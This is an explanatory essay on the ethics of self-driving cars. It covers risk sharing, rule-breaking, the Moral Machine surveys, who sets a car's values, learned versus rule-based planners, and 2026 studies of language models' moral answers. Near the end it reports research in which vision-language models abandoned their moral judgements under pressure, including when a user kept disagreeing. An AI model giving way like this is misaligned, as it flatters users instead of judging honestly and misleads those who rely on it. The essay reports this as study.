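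This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that a car should not put its passengers first, because a modest sacrifice produced a larger gain for others. It also counts against a car that ignores its passengers. But the percentages refer to a cost calculated in a model, and nobody knows how many injuries they would correspond to on a real road. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths, whereas a real driver might brake when a car turns in front of him, or learn that self-driving cars give way and exploit this. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, using one value for all of them in a scenario, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. A car on the road would have to estimate whether a particular driver had seen it, and an error could make it drive assertively when it should be cautious.

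Neither planner counts collisions between other road users, such as when the car brakes hard and a lorry behind it swerves into a cyclist.

### The careful and competent driver

A car that shares risk fairly can still create too much of it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the "careful and competent" human driver as its overall standard. The phrase echoes the Road Traffic Act 1988, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

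The standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, and harder to measure, because crash records rarely show how careful a driver usually was. A regulator could estimate it by excluding crashes that involved alcohol, speeding or a phone, but the result would depend on which other crashes it excluded.

Such a standard can apply to a single manoeuvre or to a fleet's overall record. A court trying a human driver asks whether a careful person would have made the manoeuvre in question. The 2024 act refers to a level of safety, which suggests comparing injury rates across many journeys. A fleet could have a low injury rate and still do things no careful driver would do, as Waymo's cars did when they passed school buses, so regulators need to check both injury rates and individual manoeuvres.

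The standard gives little guidance on how to share risk, since careful drivers differ in how far out they move to overtake, and options A and B might both be acceptable. Britain's Highway Code is more specific, and says drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. This minimum protects the cyclist even when a closer pass would reduce the total risk.

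*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) discusses recommendations under which deploying self-driving cars would be unethical if they increased the risk to any group of road users, even if they reduced risk overall. Suppose that when human drivers overtake a cyclist, the risk is 3.5 for the cyclist and 5 for the car's passengers. Option A would reduce the total from 8.5 to 5 but fail the condition, because the cyclist's risk would rise to 4. Option B would pass. The condition is demanding, since a small increase in one group's risk can rule out a large reduction in another's, but it prevents companies from making their customers safer by putting people outside the car at greater risk.

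### Breaking a rule to keep traffic moving

Careful drivers sometimes break traffic rules, for example by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through. The 2024 act requires a self-driving car to travel "legally", which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This definition allows occasional infractions, but does not make clear whether a company may plan them, as Waymo does when its cars cross a double yellow line to pass a parked truck.

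A moving obstacle makes the question harder. Suryana and colleagues base their study on a real case in which Tesla's driver-assistance software stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, and a human driver overtook anyway. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and nothing is coming the other way. Following the cyclist for a kilometre would take 12 minutes, compared with 2 at the speed limit. Being followed may also be unpleasant for the cyclist. The researchers cite evidence that cyclists speed up and behave differently when a vehicle follows them for a long time.

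One paper scores four paths for a car behind a cyclist. Three overtake her, with a small, medium or large gap, and the fourth stays behind. Each path is scored from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to obey the rules, a driver who wants to save time, and the cyclist, who wants space and does not want a car behind her for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Giving the policymaker more weight makes staying behind the best option, while giving the cyclist more weight favours the largest gap. Small changes in the weights can change which path scores highest.

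The researchers say they are exposing a tension, not endorsing the illegal manoeuvre. Their numbers would only weakly support it anyway. The score for obeying the rules falls gradually as the car moves out of its lane, so a car 1.5 metres out of position still gets 0.74 out of 1 at that moment. A police officer would probably treat the rule as either broken or not. It is also hard to accept a method that treats three viewpoints equally and then recommends passing the cyclist as closely as possible.

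*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* suggests a more public method. Cars would normally follow digital versions of the traffic rules, and "ethical goal functions" would guide them when breaking a rule is preferable. A function for choosing speed might include the risk of collision, the road, the weather and how other people are behaving. A company could then show how its cars had applied the function, which might also help to settle claims after a crash. The benefit depends on who writes the function, because one that the company writes in private is no different from any other cost function.

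The case for breaking a rule is strongest when obeying it would leave the car stuck and the car can detect that nobody the rule protects is there. Saving time, the reason for Tesla's rolling stops, is a weaker justification. Even when there is a good reason for an exception, companies don't each have to invent their own, because lawmakers can write exceptions into the rules, where other road users can learn them. The Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. A self-driving car in Britain could therefore legally pass the cyclist in the simulation, but it would have to wait if she were riding at 12 mph.

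## Who should choose the values a car acts on?

Carmakers currently choose most of the values their cars act on, and they do so in private. Lawmakers could set more of these values, owners could choose them as they choose a car's engine, or governments could try to follow public opinion. Surveys have shaped this debate from the start. One set from 2015 found that people wanted one kind of car for themselves and another for everybody else.

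### A car for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 participants. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and were paid 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), participants gave a median answer of 85. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

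Participants were less favourable to cars that minimised casualties when asked about buying one. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if that killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for buying.

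Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's sacrifices without making any themselves. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not regulate the algorithm and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties. The researchers warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

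To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year once most people used them, and that a law requiring the cars to sacrifice passengers to save larger groups would prevent another 20 a year. If the law delayed adoption by one year, it would take 500 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had allowed.

However, the law would prevent so few deaths only if these crashes were very rare, in which case buyers would give up almost no safety by accepting it. The surveys asked people to picture a crash in which their own car kills them, which probably made the risk feel much larger than it is. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that opinions at the start of a public debate may not last. Their finding about purchases also applies less directly to robotaxis, because passengers book a ride without choosing the car's algorithm.

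### Leaving it to the company

Carmakers know what their software can do, and a company that chooses badly may have to pay for the crashes. But many of the people its cars endanger are outside them, while its customers mostly ride inside. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) examines the period when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and notes that the way the cars are programmed would systematically change how much risk each group bears. People in the human-driven cars cannot influence that programming as customers. If buyers prefer cars that protect them, as the 2015 surveys suggest, a company that treats everyone equally may lose sales to one that does not. Robotaxi companies face some pressure to consider people outside the car, because they need permits from public authorities.

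### Letting owners decide

Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, argued in 2014 that the person in the car should make some of these choices. In his example, a car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Millar compared an engineer who settles this in advance to a doctor who treats a patient without asking, because both make a deeply personal decision for someone else.

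In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let the owner choose the car's values. At one end the car gives priority to other people, at the other it gives priority to its passengers, and in the middle it counts everyone equally. Because the owner sets the knob, they also take on some of the responsibility for what the car does.

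The comparison with medicine supports only half of this, because a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks his own life, whereas an owner who sets the knob to favour himself puts other people at risk without their consent. Millar's argument supports letting an adult travelling alone choose a car that would sacrifice him, but not one that would sacrifice the child. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add that if cars could tell people apart, owners would set them to save their own families or people like themselves.

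Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller gave a different argument against free choice in 2017. They argued that it creates a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody were. Suppose Anna and Ben each own a self-driving car and can set it either to minimise total harm or to protect its owner. If both minimise harm, each has a risk of 2. Switching to the selfish setting lowers the owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. (These numbers are invented too.)

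| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 4, Ben 1 |
| **Anna's car is selfish** | Anna 1, Ben 4 | Anna 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben's car is set to minimise harm, Anna lowers her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish setting. If his car is on the selfish setting, she lowers it from 4 to 3 by choosing the same. Ben is in the same position, so both choose the selfish setting and each faces a risk of 3, instead of the 2 they would face if both cars minimised harm. Even someone willing to share the danger fairly has a reason to switch if she suspects that others will not. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require the harm-minimising setting in every car.

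The exact numbers matter little. If a selfish setting causes more total harm than the setting that minimises it, it must add more harm to other people than it spares its owner. When owners are in similar positions, they are all worse off if everyone chooses the selfish setting. The table makes free choice look better than it is, because it includes only people who own cars. Pedestrians have no setting to choose, so selfish settings put them in more danger and give them nothing in return.

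But this is a stronger argument for having a common rule than for the particular rule that Gogoll and Müller want. A law based on Lawlor's rule against swerving into others would also stop owners from protecting themselves by endangering others. A law also can't make Anna buy a self-driving car. She may prefer to drive herself, so the reluctance in the 2015 surveys would be a problem for any government that imposed a setting.

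### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine is a website that uses a game about self-driving cars to find out what the public wants. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. Players see a picture of each outcome and click on the one they prefer. A session has 13 scenarios. One is completely random, and the other 12 test species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two scenarios for each. The software also varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about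 26 million possible scenarios.

Since several features vary at once, the researchers used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to separate their effects. For each feature, they calculated how much more likely players were to spare characters with it than characters with its opposite, averaging over the other features. The difference for age was 0.49, which means players spared the young group about three times out of four.

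The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). The preferences for sparing people who crossed legally and people of higher status were both 0.35, according to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The preferences for fit people (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course (0.06) were much weaker.

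Nearly half a million players also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of these reversed a preference. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
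- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also cared more about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets. Players from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

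The clusters do not fully match their names. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that Czechs answered like Latin Americans and Sri Lankans like western Europeans. It also reports that most of the players were young men. They had chosen to visit the site, and so few people took part in Africa that no African cluster emerged. A very large sample makes random error tiny but does not reduce this kind of bias. Awad and colleagues accept that their data do not settle what societies want, but they argue that the correlations with inequality and institutions are a good sign, since careless or random clicking would be unlikely to produce them. The correlations are reasonable evidence that the answers reflect something real about each country, though not that the percentages would hold for its whole population.

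### What the game leaves out

Awad and colleagues also admit that the game is technologically unrealistic. Players know for certain who will die and what kind of person each victim is, which no car's software could establish. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot always accurately count the people in front of them, so even a car designed to save the larger group might save the smaller one. Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped to create the game, later explained that the team included social status to show that such experiments are limited as a guide to policy.

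The most damaging criticism is that a player who thinks a car should ignore people's sex cannot say so when choosing between a man and a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one feature at a time. About half the participants had to choose between two groups, while the others could also choose to treat the groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% said cars should save women rather than men, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment. The share who wanted to save the young fell from 96.1% to 22.2% when equal treatment was an option.

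More people may have chosen the third option because "treat equally" mentioned no deaths, while the other two options said the car would kill somebody. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for ignoring personal features fell but generally remained high. The table compares these answers with the Moral Machine results.

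| Preference | Difference in the Moral Machine | Share who would ignore the feature in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 17.9% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 61.1% |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.35 | at most 46.9% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 84.7% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 88.8% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 92.6% |

The two methods agree more than the dispute suggests. Both found strong support for saving more lives and very little for considering sex or fitness. They differ most on social status. In the Moral Machine, a person's status mattered as much as whether they were obeying the law, but few people wanted a car to consider status when they could say whether it should.

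The figure for saving more lives is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair's book, which Hölzer discusses, reports that 81.6% still wanted to save more lives in the second study and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer says the study's supplement gives these figures the other way round, which would undermine one of the book's main conclusions.

Hölzer is almost certainly mistaken. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair cite the supplement's tables for both studies, and report that in the first study 60.0% wanted to save more lives and 39.7% wanted equal treatment. If Hölzer were right, support for equal treatment would have more than doubled when the researchers made that option sound less attractive. Bigman and Gray would also have had to mention such a reversal, but they name lawfulness as the only substantial change between the studies.

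In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper in *Nature*, the Moral Machine team accepted that the method can affect the result. But the team also had unpublished data from players who, after finishing a session, could adjust nine sliders, one for each preference. Setting a slider to the middle meant treating both sides equally. Among 585,531 players, the preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and the lawful stayed strong. For sex, fitness, passengers and swerving, the most common setting was the middle. Players' sliders clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on status.

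This is useful evidence about status, because players changed a preference they had just expressed. It is weaker evidence about age, because each slider started near the position that matched the player's earlier answers, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may not like to contradict themselves. It is therefore still unclear whether most people want cars to favour the young.

### What "equally" means

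In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) distinguish being impartial from having a rule for what to do, two ideas that the term "equal treatment" combines. Impartiality only excludes certain reasons for a choice, such as a person's age. A car that ignores age still needs a rule for deciding where to go, and several rules are impartial. It could choose at random, alternate between younger and older victims from one crash to the next, or stay on course.

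In one study, 102 people considered nine versions of a choice between two victims who differed in age, sex or status. Each version also let them follow a rule instead of picking a victim. Participants chose the rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. They chose it 90% of the time when the victims differed in sex, but only 41% of the time when the victims differed in age. In the age cases, most preferred to save the child.

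The sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The result for age is still a reason not to rely on the 61.1% in Bigman and Gray's second study, since some people who support equal treatment in principle may reject it once they see what the car would do. Staying on course also has limits as a general rule. If a car is heading for a mother and her child and can swerve to spare either one but not both, staying on course is impartial but kills both. The researchers suggest combining rules in such a case, so that the car first rules out killing both and then chooses at random which one to spare.

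### Asking about risk and ordinary driving

In 2019 Björn Meder and colleagues gave people situations closer to those a car would meet. The car could stay in its lane or swerve, with a known or unknown chance of hitting somebody either way. Across two experiments with 1,638 participants, judgements shifted with the probabilities when people knew them. But many people regarded staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected harm. A bad outcome also changed people's judgements of staying less than their judgements of swerving. These findings support Hölzer's case for braking better than the Moral Machine does, where the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine measured.

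Veljko Dubljević's research group has stopped studying fatal choices. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) uses realistic traffic simulations and a model of moral judgement with three parts: the agent's character or intentions, the deed and its consequences. A driver who runs a red light to get an injured passenger to hospital, and hits nobody, has a good intention and a good outcome but breaks a rule. Such studies can show how much people care about each part when the parts conflict, which a game about brake failure cannot. Applying the answers to a car is harder because a car has no character. Engineers would have to decide whether the purpose of the journey should count instead.

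Making a simulation realistic does not justify the moral judgements people make in it. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues used virtual reality to study how people make moral judgements about collisions, and argued that cars should follow these judgements because the judgements vary with context. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objected to this approach. Variation by itself proves little, since people might judge two crashes differently because the crashes differ in a morally important way, or because they had less time to think about one of them.

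### From what people prefer to what is right

The philosopher John Harris made the broadest attack on the Moral Machine project in his 2020 article *The Immoral Machine*. He compared the project to "deciding whether the world is flat" by asking what people would like the answer to be. He argued that public morality develops slowly through history, literature and experience, and that a few seconds of clicking cannot measure it.

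He is right that a majority can be wrong. Savulescu and colleagues note that people in smaller studies have favoured compatriots over foreigners and, in some cases, discriminated by race, class or disability. A government should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however many people share it.

Governments would also face problems if they left the choice to philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues point out that moral theories conflict even in the original trolley case. Utilitarians say the bystander must turn the trolley, some deontologists say he must not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, and studies have found that the way a question is framed sways them, as it does other people. A minister who consulted only philosophers could pick the ones who already agreed with her.

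Public opinion also matters, whether or not it is correct, because in a democracy people who must live with a rule should have some part in making it. This does not require every rule to match a survey. A parliament can legitimately forbid cars to favour children, as Germany's has done, even if most voters want them to. But Awad and colleagues warn that the parliament should then be ready to explain the rule when a car kills a child.

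### Using opinion without obeying it

Savulescu and colleagues propose a compromise between following surveys and ignoring them, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts John Rawls's idea that people should test their principles against their judgements about particular cases and revise either until they fit. The collective version starts with public attitudes instead of one thinker's judgements. Researchers first try to remove preferences that result from prejudice or a badly designed question. A deliberative body then compares the remaining preferences with the main moral theories and looks for a policy that fits both. Public opinion gets more weight where serious theories disagree, and less where they agree.

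Applied to the evidence above, the method rules out considering status, because few people want a car to do so when they are given the option to say so, and the idea of equal standing counts against it. The method favours saving more lives because public support is strong in every study that measured it, although the theories are divided. It does not settle whether a car should consider age, because both the theories and the public are divided.

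The method's main weakness is in resolving conflicts between theory and opinion. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, it is "not exactly clear how we decide which to modify". Two committees could therefore start with the same surveys and theories and reach opposite conclusions. Each committee would at least have to state what it overruled and why, which a carmaker working in private never has to do.

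Paulo and Kirchmair's proposal to use human rights as a tie-breaker would reduce this freedom. They argue that human rights already express an international agreement on basic values, reached over a long time. The right to equality, for example, would rule out favouring the young. Hölzer objects that governments that sign the same treaty may interpret it differently, and that several policies might be compatible with human rights. Rights could then exclude a bad option without settling which of the others to adopt.

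The tie-breaker could also fail if better surveys showed that the public was divided about how much the number of victims should matter. Kirchmair and the German scholars who reject offsetting lives both appeal to basic rights, so rights alone cannot settle their dispute.

Human rights are more useful when surveys find that moral preferences differ between countries. Hölzer asks whether each country should then have its own version of the software. A car driven from Spain into France would leave the Moral Machine's Western cluster and enter its Southern one, where players favoured the young more strongly. Paulo and Kirchmair would use regional human rights to deal with such differences. The European Convention on Human Rights binds both countries, so under their approach, crossing the border would not justify programming the car to favour the young more.

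## Can moral rules govern a model that learned from data?

If a planner has a written cost function, engineers can put moral rules there. They can find the weight given to collisions, raise it and predict how the car will respond. Many newer cars rely instead on models trained on recorded driving. These models are neural networks with up to billions of adjustable numbers, and no single number represents how important it is to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

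### Values without a formula

Suppose a company has 1,000 recordings of people driving towards someone like the woman at the kerb. In 600, the driver keeps the same speed, and in 400, the driver slows down. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles what the drivers did. If the car then always takes the action the network rates as most likely, it will keep its speed every time, even though 40% of the drivers were more careful.

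Now suppose the company first removes 300 recordings in which the driver was speeding, and that 280 of those drivers did not slow down. In the remaining 700 recordings, 380 drivers slow down and 320 do not, so the car will slow down. The filter changed how the car treats pedestrians, although its designer may have been thinking only about speed limits.

Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. Somebody has to write the reward, which may include a number much like w, the weight on a collision in the kerb example. But that number influences the model only during training, and the finished network may behave badly in situations that its training did not cover. Roff wants people to question the objectives that engineers choose. That is good advice for learned models too, but people cannot tell exactly what the car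 will do from the reward alone.

Elluswamy (2025) argues for learning values from examples in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. He leads Tesla's AI team, which gave up separate stages for perception and planning partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". In one of his examples, a car can avoid a puddle by moving into the oncoming lane. A formula that weighs the puddle against the danger of the other lane is hard to write, but anyone who can see that the road is empty knows what to do. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems" and saying that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

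A formula can handle the basic case, since Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car went round an obstacle once crossing the lane markings carried a penalty. But Elluswamy is right that nobody could write out every variation. His claim about human values is more doubtful, because recordings show what drivers do, which is often not what they think is right. A model trained on recordings of the Portland drivers who stopped less often for black pedestrians could learn to do the same. Drivers also roll through stop signs. When Tesla's cars did this in 2022, the behaviour came from a written setting that the company could switch off. If a network had learned the habit from recordings, Tesla would have had to retrain it or add a rule.

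### What current cars use

Tesla's cars use a single network that takes in camera video and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Wayve and Waabi also develop such "end-to-end" systems (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). In September 2026 Mercedes-Benz signed a deal to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026). A Mercedes manager could announce in 2016 whom the company's cars would protect first, but with a fully learned driver the company would have to test the car to find out.

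Waymo combines learning with separate checks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that large "teacher" models learn to drive, and smaller "student" models learn from them and run in the car. Another model, the Critic, flags dangerous or unlawful behaviour and uncomfortable braking, and Waymo creates better alternatives to use as training examples. The way Waymo tunes the Critic therefore helps determine how much safety, legality and comfort each affect the car's driving.

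In Waymo's cars, a validation layer checks each path that the learned driver proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that applies physical limits and traffic laws. The post also calls the layer "AI-based" and doesn't specify which checks are fixed code, so the layer is probably more than a list of written rules.

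Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo would benefit if regulators agreed, but it has tried these systems and has the best published safety record. That record doesn't prove that the validation layer is responsible, because Waymo's cars also have more kinds of sensor than Tesla's and use detailed maps. The layer also doesn't guarantee lawful driving. Waymo described it in December 2025, and its cars were still illegally passing school buses the following month.

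Nvidia, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, uses another combination. In its design, a conventional planner and a learned model that reasons about the scene each propose a path, and an arbitration layer picks one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry summit.

### Training for a crash

Keeling conceded that a trained network may have no component where a rule about crashes could go, but argued that people still need a standard for judging what it does. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends go further, arguing that even when people know the right answer to a trolley case, engineers may be right not to train a car to follow it.

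They imagine two programmers on the same team who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to leave unavoidable crashes out of the training data, because they are rare and including them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. The other wants half the data to cover such crashes, because the car must do the right thing when one happens.

Crash training could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a fleet meets ten dilemmas a year in which it must hit either five people or one. Without crash training, it hits the five in half of them, killing 30 people, and another 1,000 people die in its other crashes. With crash training, it always hits the one person, so the dilemmas cause only 10 deaths, but its ordinary driving gets slightly worse and 1,100 people die in other crashes. Total deaths rise from 1,030 to 1,110. In this case, programmers who want to save the most lives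 should leave out crash training, even though the fleet will then sometimes hit five people instead of one.

Basl and Behrends suppose that crash training makes ordinary driving worse, but do not measure by how much. In this example, crash training would be worth doing if it caused fewer than 20 extra deaths elsewhere. Simulation may have reduced this harm, because companies can now generate dangerous scenes without giving up ordinary ones. Tesla, for example, can take a recorded scene and make another vehicle cut across the car's path.

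The argument also applies better to principles about totals than to prohibitions. Lawlor's rule forbids a car to endanger someone on the pavement, even if doing so would reduce deaths elsewhere. But a separate check could enforce that rule without changing the training data.

### Adding explicit rules

*Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles* (Gros et al., 2024) proposes a larger role for written rules. Learned networks would recognise objects and predict how they will move, while a layer of explicit models and rules would plan the car's path, guided by a written "ethical goal function". Geisslinger's planner has roughly this structure, since a network makes the predictions and a formula chooses the path. Under the Gros proposal, developers would be responsible for how well the car drives, and regulators would check its ethical goals.

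The public would help write the goal function. Gros and colleagues start with a list that includes physical and psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. People would rank these in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their reasoning and suggest anything the list is missing. This would correct a weakness of the Moral Machine, whose results do not show whether players spared children because children are vulnerable or because everyone deserves a certain number of years of life.

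The proposal is most convincing about correcting mistakes. Engineers can change a written rule, whereas removing the effect of one bad example from a trained network is difficult. The paper's main example is weaker, because it criticises Wayve's GAIA-1 as a system for driving, but the network it describes generates video of driving scenes. The researchers also admit that writing rules by hand is slow, expensive and prone to error. A written rule can only protect people whom the learned part of the system detects correctly. Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, so even a perfect rule about pedestrians would not have applied to her.

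Explicit rules also contain value judgements. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* mentions one set that the industry has developed, known as responsibility-sensitive safety. Its minimum gap behind another car is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car might brake as hard as b_max. Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a and b_min are 2 and 4 metres per second squared. If b_max is 8, the gap must be about 23 metres, but if b_max is 6, 19 metres is enough. Whoever chooses b_max therefore decides how hard a stop by the front car the rear car must be ready for.

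A check like this can reject a dangerous path, but it cannot choose between acceptable ones. When a car overtakes a cyclist, a close pass and a wider one might both satisfy the check, and the learned model would then determine how much of the risk the cyclist bears.

### How language models answer dilemmas

Some driving systems now include vision-language models, which process images and text together. Waymo uses one to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle or a police officer's hand signals, but finds these models too slow to control the car directly. Three studies from early 2026 measured the moral preferences of language and vision-language models by testing their answers to dilemmas, not their driving.

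Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Most answered 10,000 scenarios like those in the Moral Machine, and those that reason at length before answering got 5,000. For each model, Takemoto calculated the strength of nine preferences, such as sparing the young, and measured the distance D between these nine numbers and the human results. On average,

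D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the model's size. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the human answers, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained only half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially if they were small.

Takemoto's trend could matter in cars, which need small models. Nvidia shrinks a model of 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use on the road. If the trend held, a model 17 times smaller would be about a third further from the human answers, though a small model that learned from a larger one might not follow it.

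Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested whether vision-language models keep to their moral judgements under pressure. They gave 23 models pictures with a description of a moral situation, then applied five kinds of pressure meant to leave the right answer unchanged. On average, the models changed their judgement in 40.3% of cases.

| Pressure | Judgements that changed |
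|---|---|
| Forcing the answer to begin with the opposite verdict | about 63% |
| A user who keeps disagreeing, for up to five turns | about 59% |
| A misleading justification in the text | about 43% |
| A misleading justification written on the picture | about 25% |
| A tick or cross added to the picture | about 12% |

Larger models were not reliably less likely to change their judgements when a user kept disagreeing. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 changed about 72% of its judgements, while the 27-billion-parameter version changed 90%. Asking models to review their own answers was the most effective remedy, but it restored only about 38% of the changed judgements.

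Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because a justification can include new claims about the people involved. A model that interprets a car's camera images is also unlikely to face persistent disagreement. Text in those images is more relevant, since streets are full of signs and advertisements.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, compared models' answers to the same dilemmas in words and in pictures. They built 84,240 samples and tested six models. Each model answered from a short text, from a picture in the style of a video game, and from its own description of the picture. Using the description helps separate the effect of seeing the picture from the effect of having more detail.

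The number of lives at stake affected most models' choices much more when the dilemma was presented in text than in pictures. In the text version, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With pictures, the figure stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the numbers were. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a research model with little safety filtering, rarely acted in the text version but almost always did with pictures.

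The researchers also estimated what drove each model's choices in a trolley case. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Chinese model, who the people were accounted for 58% of the total influence when the model used its own description and 95% when it used the picture. That share also rises when the number of lives matters less, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the model discriminated more strongly. In a separate test that varied one trait at a time, the models' preferences between groups mostly weakened with pictures. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent about numbers of lives, and a larger Qwen model was steadier than the small one, so the problem may be fixable.

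These results show that a company cannot test a model's moral judgements in text and assume they will be the same for camera images. They do not show that a car with such a model would drive immorally, because the pictures were simple game scenes with the dilemma written on them, and Waymo trains its model further on driving data.

### Is the majority the right target?

Takemoto's measure rewards agreement with the average Moral Machine player. Suppose a model matched the human results exactly, except that it ignored age, status, fitness and sex. Its distance from them would be

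√(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.63

where a perfect match scores 0. The model would lose points for the impartiality that German law requires of self-driving cars. It would also lose points for ignoring status, which is what most people want when a survey lets them say so. Takemoto acknowledges that the human data come mostly from Western countries and are not a universal moral standard.

The machine-learning researcher Ravikumar proposes learning several ethical loss functions from people's choices, since people may not agree on one, and combining them with methods from voting theory. This avoids reducing their disagreement to a single average, but functions learned from the Moral Machine's forced choices would still give some weight to a person's sex.

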